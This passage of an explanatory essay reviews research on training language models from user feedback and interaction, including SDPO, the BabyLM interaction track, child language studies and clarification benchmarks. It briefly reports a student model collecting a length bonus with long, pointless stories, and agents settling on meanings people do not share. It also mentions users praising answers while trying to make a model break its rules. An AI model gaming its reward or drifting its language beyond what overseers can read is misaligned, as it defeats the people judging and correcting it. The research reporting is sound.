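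In their example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The assistant answers, "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The software gives the model the original request again, this time with the complaint attached as a future message to take into account. It then compares two probabilities for each word of the old answer, one with the complaint in view and one without. The score for a word is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second:

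A = log [π(word | request, reply, earlier words) / π(word | request, earlier words)]

Suppose the model originally gives "water" a probability of 0.60 at that point in the answer, but only 0.05 when the complaint is included in its input. The score is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes the word much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.90, its score is about +0.25, and training makes it slightly more likely. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right. The user's complaint allows training to treat the two parts differently, even though she didn't say which words to remove.

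The same comparison limits the damage from replies that aren't feedback. If the assistant has just written an email and the user's next message is "What is 27\*4?", the message has little bearing on the email, so the probabilities barely change and the scores stay close to zero.

SDPO needs no annotators or reward model, but the model it trains must already be able to improve its answers in response to a complaint. The method then makes the improved behaviour permanent, so that the next user doesn't have to complain.

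Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. The table shows percentage scores for two sizes of Qwen3. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
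| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on everything, though mostly by a point or two. The smaller one improved a lot on AlpacaEval but got worse at the hard prompts, which are mainly mathematics and programming. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models get a weaker or less stable signal from users' replies. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat rather than on selected conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly.

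When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, its AlpacaEval score dropped from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers. The training that produced the gains was a third case of a model learning from complaints about another system's answers.

The researchers also offer a mathematical reason to expect SDPO to give users what they want. It assumes that users choose their replies rationally, with a reply becoming exponentially more likely the more reward it brings them, and that the model treats the reply as evidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. If both assumptions hold, the average score of an answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term, log Z.

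Kleine Buening and colleagues call this picture highly stylised, and it is weaker than it first appears because the normalising term also depends on the answer, so the two parts can cancel. If a user would value an answer equally whatever she said next, its average score is zero, whether she loved the answer or hated it. The experiments are better evidence that the method works than the derivation is.

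SDPO can also update a model after every reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with simulated users, one of whom preferred short, casual answers suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the updated model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. This shows that learning from each reply can work, but the conditions were easy because the simulated user commented only on its preferences. Qwen3-8B both wrote the user's replies and judged the results.

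A model with the user's preferences written into its prompt did about as well. A stored note may therefore work as well as changing the model's weights when a preference fits in a sentence, such as liking a dark crust, and the note is much easier to delete.

### How much a user's reply contains

Conversation logs contain a lot of feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 examples and found that training on them helped. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in most of the later messages. But when GPT-4o-mini labelled the same messages, it chose the right one of six labels only 49% of the time.

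Praise was an especially poor training signal because it was rare and tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic than average. In one of the two logs, many of the users who praised an answer had been trying to get the model to break its rules.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests, either with the user's complaint in view or from scratch, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. Two logs and two models gave four comparisons on each benchmark. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on answers written with the complaint in view raised scores in three comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered scores in all four. The worst case was Mistral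 trained on WildChat, which scored 51.7 with answers written from scratch and 31.8 with answers informed by the complaint.

This training may teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which is a bad habit when the request is already precise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. If the rewritten answer is vegan and the training example contains only the first request, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who asked only for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which pieces of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it chose 47.9% of them. To train a shared model on the rest, engineers would need something like RLHI's persona to show whose preference each piece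 reflects.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who also wrote the 2024 paper, nevertheless argue that Liu and colleagues underrated user feedback because they relied on other models to judge the answers. To test this, they planted errors in good answers to programming, mathematics and logic questions. For example, they might reverse a cause and its effect, or remove the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the damaged answers after varying amounts of simulated feedback. The table shows how often the models repaired the error.

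| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A full correction improved Qwen3-8B about three times as much as telling it only that it had made a mistake, which is the clearest evidence in these studies of what a sentence adds to a bare signal of disapproval. The stronger model needed less help because it found most of the errors on its own. As models improve, replies about mistakes of this kind may teach them less, and more of what is left to learn will come from replies about things no model could work out, such as one person's taste.

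With real users' feedback, the share of problems that Gemini 3 Flash fixed rose from 70% to 89%, and for Qwen3-8B it rose from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors because a model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts on real feedback agreed only weakly with a human checker's. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, was 0.24 for real feedback and 0.81 for the planted errors.

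Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only with feedback, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge both versions of the answer. It preferred the repaired version just 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% when Qwen3-8B had made the repairs. A judge seems to miss errors that a model of similar ability can't find by itself, and to favour changes of style instead.

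This probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues used model judges throughout, but the same judge, GPT-4, scored both of their benchmarks, and the models trained with feedback did better on one of them. Also, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether feedback helps a model revise an answer. They expect the result to carry over to training but haven't shown that it does.

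If they are right about judges, RLHI's filter may remove some of the most informative corrections along with the noise. It discards a rewrite when a reward model scores the original answer higher, which may well happen when the user has supplied information that other models lack. SDPO avoids this problem because it has no judge in its training, but it also has no safeguard against learning from a user who is wrong or hostile.

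### What the models learned

Most of the improvements in these studies are in following instructions and suiting the user's taste, partly because the methods target these. RLHI builds its persona by asking a model how the user prefers the assistant to respond. This persona could easily record that a woman likes short answers but omit that her oven runs hot. In SDPO's personalisation experiments, the judge was told to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and to ignore whether the answers were true.

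Some of this is common sense, broadly defined. A person who asks for "YES or NO" doesn't want a sentence, and a listener who needs to be told so lacks some everyday judgement about people. But it is a small part of the common sense that Davis and Marcus asked about in their questions on carrots, pins and polyester salads.

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran two standard tests of common sense, but only to check that SDPO hadn't damaged anything. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and in HellaSwag the model picks the ending that best fits a short description.

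| Test | Qwen3-8B before SDPO | After | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.5% | 78.7% | about 1.2 points |
| HellaSwag | 57.2% | 57.1% | about 0.5 points |

Both changes are well within the margin of error. Training on replies from thousands of real conversations made the model better at doing what people asked, but didn't measurably change its common sense on these tests.

This is weak evidence that conversation can't teach common sense. People mostly use chatbots for writing, analysis and programming, so their complaints are probably about length, format and bugs. Few people in such a log would have reason to tell the assistant that a hot tin scorches a table. The two tests also have the usual faults of multiple-choice questions, and a model could become more sensible in conversation without getting better at choosing HellaSwag endings.

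A fairer experiment would collect conversations in which people reply to mistakes of everyday judgement, such as advice to walk to the car wash. It would train one model on the full conversations and another on the same conversations without the replies. It could then test both models on new pairs of questions like those of Li and colleagues, in which a small edit changes the right answer.

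## Whether interaction teaches what reading does not

A learner with a partner often has advantages besides the partner's replies. It may hear more words, or the partner may know things that its books don't cover. To measure the effect of the replies, an experiment needs two copies of the same learner, each given the same number of words. One copy has a partner who responds to what it does, while the other gets a recording, preferably of that partner responding to someone else. If the first copy then does better on a test of everyday knowledge, it probably learned something from the replies.

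Studies of children and of small language models each meet some of these conditions, but few of them measured common sense.

### Live speech and recordings

Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, had Mandarin speakers read to nine-month-old American babies and play with them over twelve sessions. Afterwards the babies could tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't distinguish, about as well as babies in Taiwan. Babies who got the same material from the same speakers on video or as sound alone did no better than babies who had heard only English.

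Besides responding, the live speakers sat in the room, looked at the babies and held up toys, and any of this might have helped. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) came closer to testing responsiveness alone in *Skype Me!*, a study of 36 two-year-olds who were taught made-up verbs. Some children were taught by a person in the room and some by a person on a video call. The rest watched a recording of a video call with another child. Only the children whose partner responded to them learned the verbs, and it made no difference whether she was in the room or on a call.

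This is good evidence that replies help toddlers learn words, but it may be weaker evidence about machines, because the replies could work mainly by holding a child's attention. In *Two are better than one* (2018), Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl found brain activity suggesting that babies had learned Mandarin sounds from videos if another baby watched with them. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so it is unlikely to have taught them the sounds. A toddler can ignore a video of somebody answering another child, but next-word prediction trains a model on every word of a recording, whoever the speaker was addressing.

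Learning sounds and verbs is also different from learning common sense. A child could learn a new verb on a video call without knowing that a hot tin can damage a table.

### What parents correct

Researchers have argued for over fifty years about whether parents correct their children's language. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) studied transcripts of three children and found that parents' approval hardly depended on grammar. When a girl said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", her mother told her that was right, but when a child said a grammatical sentence about an "animal farmhouse", the mother objected because the building was a lighthouse.

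Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied a less obvious kind of correction. Parents who want to check what a child means often repeat the idea in standard form. If a child says "he falled down", a parent may ask "He fell down? Where?" In recordings of five children, adults did this more often after mistakes than after correct sentences, and the children often took up the new form or acknowledged it. The two studies are compatible, since a parent can correct a verb without expressing disapproval.

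Linguists cared about this dispute because of grammar, but Brown and Hanlon's result is more encouraging for teaching common sense, because the parents overlooked grammatical errors and corrected false statements. If conversation mainly corrects false beliefs, it may be better for teaching everyday facts than verb endings. However, Brown and Hanlon didn't test whether the children remembered the facts, and an adult can only correct a false belief that a child expresses.

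### Learning one child's words without talking to anyone

A machine can also learn from a recording of a child's life. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances from 61 hours of video, recorded by a camera that a child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned to match each frame with what adults were saying at that moment, and not with what they said at other times. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

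The model produced no speech and had no influence on its visual input. So a learner can connect some words to things without interaction, provided it can see. This is evidence for the perceptual view and against the need for a partner.

The recordings were still partly a product of interaction. The child turned towards things and picked them up, and the adults talked about what he was holding, which probably made the words easier to match to objects. The model benefited from an exchange it took no part in, as a language model does when it reads the baking forum. The test also covered only 22 categories of things, and recognising a ball doesn't require knowing that it will roll off a sloping table.

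### Small models with a teacher

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly the amount a person might hear while growing up. This gives researchers the fixed word limit they need to compare interaction with reading fairly. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition with an interaction track, in which a small student model could learn from a larger teacher model. The teacher could write text for the student or rate its answers, but the student had no access to the teacher's internal probabilities. Everything the teacher wrote for the student counted towards the 100 million words, and the student could write up to 100 million words of its own.

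The organisers built a baseline for this track in which a teacher corrects the student's writing. It works like this:

1. The software divides the training text into 20 portions, one for each round, and cuts each portion into passages of 512 tokens.
2. The student, a small network with the design of GPT-2, receives the first 256 tokens of a passage and writes a continuation.
3. The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads both and writes a version that is grammatical, coherent and relevant to the opening.
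4. The student trains by next-word prediction on the opening and the teacher's version together, going over the round's material seven times.
5. In two more passes, preference optimisation makes the teacher's version more likely and the student's own version less likely.

The updated student then starts the next round with new passages, so the teacher always sees the student's current mistakes. This counts as interaction, although the student changes only between batches of corrections.

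Step 5 uses a method called SimPO, which minimises this loss for each pair of continuations:

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Here x is the opening, y⁺ is the teacher's version and y⁻ is the student's. π is the probability the student gives to a continuation, and |y| is the number of tokens in it. Dividing by length makes the method compare average log probabilities per token, so a long correction isn't at a disadvantage. The organisers set β to 2 and γ to 1. The γ term keeps the loss high until the teacher's version is more likely by a clear margin. Unlike the DPO loss in RLHI, this loss doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

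Suppose the average log probability per token is −3 for the teacher's version and −2 for the student's. The student's average is likely to be higher at first because the student wrote that version. The expression inside σ is then −6 + 4 − 1 = −3, and the loss is about 3.05. If training swaps the two averages, the expression becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

The table compares the corrected student with three other models.

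| Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 with a teacher's corrections | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Winner of the interaction track | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Best text-only baseline, GPT-BERT | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

The macro average is the mean of the other two columns. The corrected student beat ordinary GPT-2 by 1.1 points overall, but it did worse on the language tasks, which include the test of world knowledge. Its whole advantage came from the human-likeness tests, which measure, for example, whether people slow down at words the model gives low probability, and whether the model inflects invented words as people do. GPT-BERT is a different kind of network. Its lead shows that a better network design made far more difference than the teacher did, not that reading beats interaction.

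### Why the comparison is weak

The corrected student and ordinary GPT-2 differ in more than the presence of a teacher. GPT-2 went through the whole corpus ten times, while the corrected student saw each portion in only one round. The student also trained on the teacher's continuations instead of the original ones, so it apparently never read the second half of any passage. Its lower score on the language tasks could come from losing half of the human text, in which case the score would not be evidence against corrections.

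The teacher could make interaction look more useful than it is. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, none of which count toward the word budget. A student that improved might have benefited from the knowledge that went into the teacher's sentences, whether or not those sentences responded to its mistakes.

The teacher's completions may not even have been responses to the student's text. The teacher's prompt contains instructions to correct that text, or to write something independent if it is incomprehensible, and ends with "produce your own completion". A student early in its training probably writes a lot that is incomprehensible. The experiment lacked a control in which the teacher continues the same passages without seeing the student's attempt. In the RLHI experiments on real users' complaints, a similar control accounted for nearly all of the gain on one of the two tests.

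Charpentier and colleagues report one score for each model and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. A difference of 1.1 points might disappear if they trained both models again.

### A teacher that marks stories

The track's winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), trained its student model with scores instead of corrections. The student first learned next-word prediction on 90% of the corpus, then wrote 331,200 stories from the same fairy-tale opening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave each story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity. The student was then rewarded for high-scoring stories and penalized for moving too far from its earlier version.

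The reward also included a bonus for length, because very short stories gave the teacher little to judge. With the penalty left out, the reward was:

R = (1/1.4) × (total points/9 + 0.4 × length/100)

A full-length story that earned no points would still get 0.4/1.4, or about 29% of the highest possible reward. The least trained student learned to collect this reward by writing long stories, which the teacher continued to give almost no points.

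Better-trained students did improve. Mayer Martins and colleagues report that a million words of this interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training. Their evidence is that a student that read 90 million words and then took the story lessons scored higher than one that read 500 million words and had no lessons. But the first student had trained to earn high scores from the same teacher that graded the test, on the same story opening. The result shows that training with a teacher is an efficient way to raise that teacher's scores, but not that the student learned as much about anything else as it would have from another 410 million words.

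Most scores on the challenge's standard tests barely changed. The largest gain was in entity tracking, where a model reads about objects being moved between boxes and picks the right contents from five options. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Keeping track of where things are is part of common sense, and telling coherent stories plausibly gives a student practice at it. But the test gives odd results for models of this size. In another team's experiments, a model that scored 55.6% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50% scored 40.9% on entity tracking, well above a sister model with much better grammar. This makes the 2.8-point gain hard to interpret.

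### World knowledge near chance

The challenge's most direct test of common sense is EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), which covers physical and social knowledge that people take for granted. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left. The model should then assign a higher probability to the piano being on his right than on his left. Random guessing would score 50% on the test.

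On EWoK, models in the interaction track stayed within a few points of 50% throughout training, and most text-only models did little better. Hardly any of these models had learned enough for a difference to appear, so the EWoK results can't show which way of learning is better for common sense. However, one text-only entry reported an improvement of about 20% after splitting words into meaningful parts, such as a stem and an ending. If that result holds up, models of this size can improve on the test, and how they process text may matter more than whether anyone replies to them.

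Small models may also be unable to use a conversation as large ones do. Charpentier and colleagues found that training on 100 million words was not enough for a model to learn reliably from examples in its prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A current assistant can use a correction such as "no, darker than that" in its next answer, whereas a BabyLM student can benefit only after training has changed its weights. The challenge therefore tests a rather limited form of conversation.

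### Practising dialogue

Two teams at the 2025 workshop tried to make small models better conversational partners. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on conversations between children and caregivers, 10 million words in all. In tests, the model picked a child's real reply over a random one of the same length 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary baseline. It was much worse than the baseline at grammar, and its EWoK score was 50.2%.

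The team then compared further training with and without a responsive teacher. In one version, the model learned from recorded pairs of real and random replies, and its score on the dialogue test rose to 68.4%. In four others, the model wrote its own replies and received a reward based on a teacher model's answers or judgements. All four scored lower than before, between 60.6% and 63.7%. The model therefore learned more about conversation from fixed recordings than from interaction, although the recordings had an advantage because they closely resembled the test.

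*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies contingency, which means replying promptly and meaningfully to what the other person has just said. Small models are very bad at this. When the researchers asked one what it liked to do in summer, its reply repeated the question and stated that winter was about to begin.

ContingentChat starts with two turns from a recorded telephone call. The student model writes the next turn, and the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes a better one. Preference optimisation then moves the student towards the teacher's version, over five rounds with different calls. The best student scored 0.496 on a combined measure of how well its sentences fit together, compared with 0.425 for the base model. EWoK scores stayed between 49.3% and 51.5% for all the models that had a teacher.

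The sample conversations did worse with human readers than on the automatic measure. The readers judged two of the four students grammatical and cohesive, but none passed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness or coherence. The teacher was grammatical and cohesive in three of the four cases, but it also failed on the other four features every time. Llama can write coherent English, so perhaps even a capable speaker can't keep up a sensible conversation with a partner that makes no sense.

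Salhan and colleagues also tested whether a teacher should match its language to the learner. They used a different teacher that moved from simple to advanced English over five stages, and then ran the stages in reverse. The average benchmark scores at the end were 30.727 and 30.728. This doesn't rule out a benefit from adapting to a learner, because both schedules were fixed in advance.

Interaction has helped language models learn vocabulary. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024), a student model tried to continue a text and a teacher demonstrated better continuations. According to a summary by Padovani and colleagues, the student learned words better than a model that only read. Knowing a word's typical contexts is a modest kind of knowledge, but this is one of the few clear successes for interaction at this scale.

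### Rewards that imitate a parent

In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) announced another baseline for the interaction track, with a reward based on how parents react. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) have since tested that idea on a larger scale in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* Theirs is the best controlled of these experiments because each comparison uses the same small model and repeats the training from several random starting points.

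The learner first read up to 10 million words that caregivers had said to children. The team then trained reward models on recorded conversations to predict how a caregiver would react to an utterance. One predicted whether the caregiver would ask "what?", and another whether she would reuse the structure of the child's sentence, as in "I eat" followed by "Mommy eats too". The learner then produced its own utterances and adjusted to the predicted reactions. The table shows how much, in percentage points, this changed the probability that an utterance was grammatical.

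| Reaction that the learner trained to get | After reading 1 million words | After reading 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver acknowledges ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Caregiver responds with warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

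None of these rewards reliably improved the learner's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. An artificial reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did, so the training method was capable of improving this ability. Liu and colleagues conclude that parents' reactions changed what the learner said, but they found no sign that it had learned general rules.

The large drop in the last row is probably related to Chouinard and Clark's reformulations. A parent who corrects "he falled down" to "he fell down" stays on the child's topic, so a learner trained to keep parents on topic may be rewarded for mistakes. A child can find the correction in the parent's words, but a single score for staying on topic leaves it out. The reward also led the learner to use more content words and a more varied vocabulary, though Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it had learned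 more about what those words described.

### The 2026 challenge

The organisers dropped the separate interaction track for 2026. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that it had attracted too few entries and that none had beaten the models in the main text-only track. This slightly understates the storytelling model's result. Its macro average of 37.6 was higher than those of both winners in the text-only track, 36.6 and 35.5, although a text-only model from the accompanying workshop reached 39.0 and the organisers' GPT-BERT scored higher still.

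The change makes the contest fairer. Teams may now use a teacher model in either of the English text tracks, under the same limits as everyone else, and the organisers have kept the correction baseline for comparison. The workshop is in Budapest at the end of October 2026, so the overall results are not yet out. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the official tests again include EWoK. Shortly before the deadline, the organisers also added the English part of Global PIQA, which tests practical knowledge about physical things. The new results should therefore be better evidence about common sense than those of 2025, if any of the models score well enough.

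### Whether the partner has to be a person

In all these experiments with small models, the partner was software. A teacher model is much better than the Roadmap's scripted Teacher because it can respond to answers nobody anticipated. But two machines that learn together can succeed at their task without learning anything a person would recognise as language.

The standard demonstration is a referential game, in which one player must get another to pick out a particular thing. In the version by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017), the sender sees two pictures, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver sees the two pictures and the symbol, and chooses a picture. Both earn a reward if the choice is right. The symbols mean nothing at first, but training strengthens choices that happen to work, and the pair soon succeeds nearly every time.

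The symbols agents use in the game need not mean "dog" or "car", because the reward does not favor human categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that agents trained on photographs could still play the game when the pictures were random noise. The symbols must therefore have tracked some visual pattern that has little to do with dogs or cars.

Starting with English doesn't fully solve this. When a model that already writes English trains only to succeed at a task, its language tends to move away from human usage, which researchers call language drift. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman had agents describe cartoon scenes to each other. Sometimes the grammar broke down, which is easy to notice. The agents also gave the grammatical sentence "Mike has a hat" a meaning that people don't, which is harder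 to notice. If the sender says it for every picture with a tree, and the receiver has learned to choose the tree, both get their reward, but a person who looks for a hat will choose the wrong picture.

Two kitchen robots that trained only with each other could settle on a meaning for "done" in the same way. They would agree about every cake but might take them all out of the oven raw.

Engineers have several ways to limit drift. One is to penalise a model for straying from an earlier model, which is common in RLHF and which Mayer Martins and colleagues also did. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman had an unchanging language model propose several sentences and used the game only to choose among them. Another way is to stop the listener from learning, so that it can't adapt to a private code. In an experiment by Stöpler and colleagues (2025) that Padovani and colleagues describe, one model summarised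 a passage and a second model with fixed weights had to answer a question from the summary alone. The training changed how the first model wrote but didn't improve its scores on language tests.

All these remedies keep the agents close to English as people have already written it, which protects what the model learned from its corpus but adds nothing to it. Two agents can create a convention just by agreeing on it, but agreement can't establish a fact about hot tins, which at least one of them has to have read, heard from a person or found out by touching a tin.

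A teacher model's knowledge comes mostly from text. When Llama corrects a student model's story, it draws on the trillions of tokens it was trained on to respond to what the student has just written. Success with such a teacher would be evidence that responsive teaching passes on the contents of a corpus efficiently, but not that the corpus lacks something, so supporters of the textual view could fairly cite the result as support. The student would also inherit the teacher's mistakes. For example, a teacher that recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed will mark the right answer, driving, as wrong. Salhan and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, that students with a single teacher may simply have picked up its style.

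A teacher model is good enough for testing whether replies help a learner, but testing whether people's replies contain something that text doesn't would require human teachers. Researchers could rerun the correction baseline with people in place of Llama and keep everything else the same. At about 1.3 tokens per word, 100 million words make roughly 254,000 passages. If each correction took three minutes, that would be about 12,700 hours, or six years' work for one person. This would be a lot of work for a university laboratory, but not for a company that already pays people to rate its models' answers.

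## Whether systems check that they have understood

A kitchen robot could learn everything about baking from books or teachers and still get a particular cake wrong. If a woman tells it to "take the cake out when it's done", she hasn't said how she judges "done". The robot has to notice this and ask while she is still there to answer. Knowing when to ask is part of common sense, and practice in conversation is an obvious way to learn it.

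### How two people settle what was meant

The evidence of understanding that a listener can give depends on how much of an utterance she took in. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states: she may not have noticed that anyone spoke, noticed but not caught the words, heard the words correctly but not understood what the speaker meant, or understood it. She can be in different states for different parts of a sentence.

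The robot understands which cake the woman means and that it should come out of the oven. It has heard "done" correctly but can't tell what she means by it. Asking "Done by the skewer or by the colour?" shows her which word it didn't understand and implies that the rest was clear. She says to go by the colour, which should be nearly chocolate. The robot repeats this, and she says yes and goes upstairs.

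If every confirmation needed another one, the person and the robot would never finish. Clark and Brennan explain that continued attention or a fitting next step needs no separate reply, so both can stop confirming once the robot starts watching the crust.

Suppose the robot had asked instead, "Do you mean the cake in the oven?" If there is only one cake in the kitchen, the robot can already identify which one she means, so her answer can't change what it does.

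Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the work that speaker and listener do between them, which explains why she said only "done". It is often easier to say something short and let the listener ask than to work out a complete instruction in advance. A needless question adds to that work, but a listener that never asks is also a problem, because people leave things out expecting to be asked.

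### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the robot has the wrong idea of "done", and asking takes half a minute of the woman's time. If the mistake would leave the cake too pale, she can put it back for five minutes. The expected loss is 0.05 × 5, or a quarter of a minute, so the robot shouldn't ask. If the mistake would burn the cake and waste two hours of her time, the expected loss is six minutes, so it should.

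Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a test called Ask2Decide, in which a program calculates whether a question was worth asking. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks, has to make a plan without knowing whether some fact holds. The value of finding out is:

Δ = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it does)

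A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The formula finds the safest plan and calculates its largest possible loss, Δ. If one plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the system doesn't need to ask the question.

In one of their tasks, an agent plans a blend of ingredients for sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent that knows everything else gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its Δ is 0.093.

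### How often models ask

People rarely ask for clarification. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites one study of transcribed British English in which about 3.5% of turns led to a clarification request, and another that found 3% to 6%. A low rate of clarification requests from a model may therefore be normal.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares models with people in the same position, using 100 conversations from each of three collections. One person in each conversation was a kind of expert: an emotional supporter, an English teacher or someone asking for donations. For each of the expert's messages, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions, distinguishing clarifications, which check what the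 other person meant, from follow-ups, which ask for more about something already understood.

| Conversation | Clarifications, people | Clarifications, GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% | 27.87% | 10.78% |
| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% | 12.04% | 11.56% |
| Asking for donations | 0.28% | 0% | 8.18% | 1.66% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model was on average 77.5% less likely than people to do any of these things or to give an acknowledgement such as "I see". The gap varied a lot. For example, GPT-3.5 followed up about as often as the English teachers did.

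The model also asked at different moments from the people. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and almost zero for clarifications. But people's agreement with each other was only about 0.375 in the emotional support conversations, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from real chatbot conversations, in WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. Its best-known finding, that people clarify three times as often as language models, compares chatbot users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, with chatbots, which did so in 2% of theirs. The people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the finding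 doesn't show that a person in the chatbot's place would have clarified more often.

Users' reactions are better evidence of a problem. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to chatbots, but in only 3% of messages to human assistants. Chatbots also gave more than the user asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, which varied between the collections.

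The same researchers built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 requests in WildChat. Each request has one correct response, which is to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. Seven models averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing, because they nearly always answered. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of the others.

These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. The researchers chose them by predicting how users would continue the conversation. For example, they labeled "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, although a list of common causes seems a reasonable first reply.

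### Why rating single answers discourages questions

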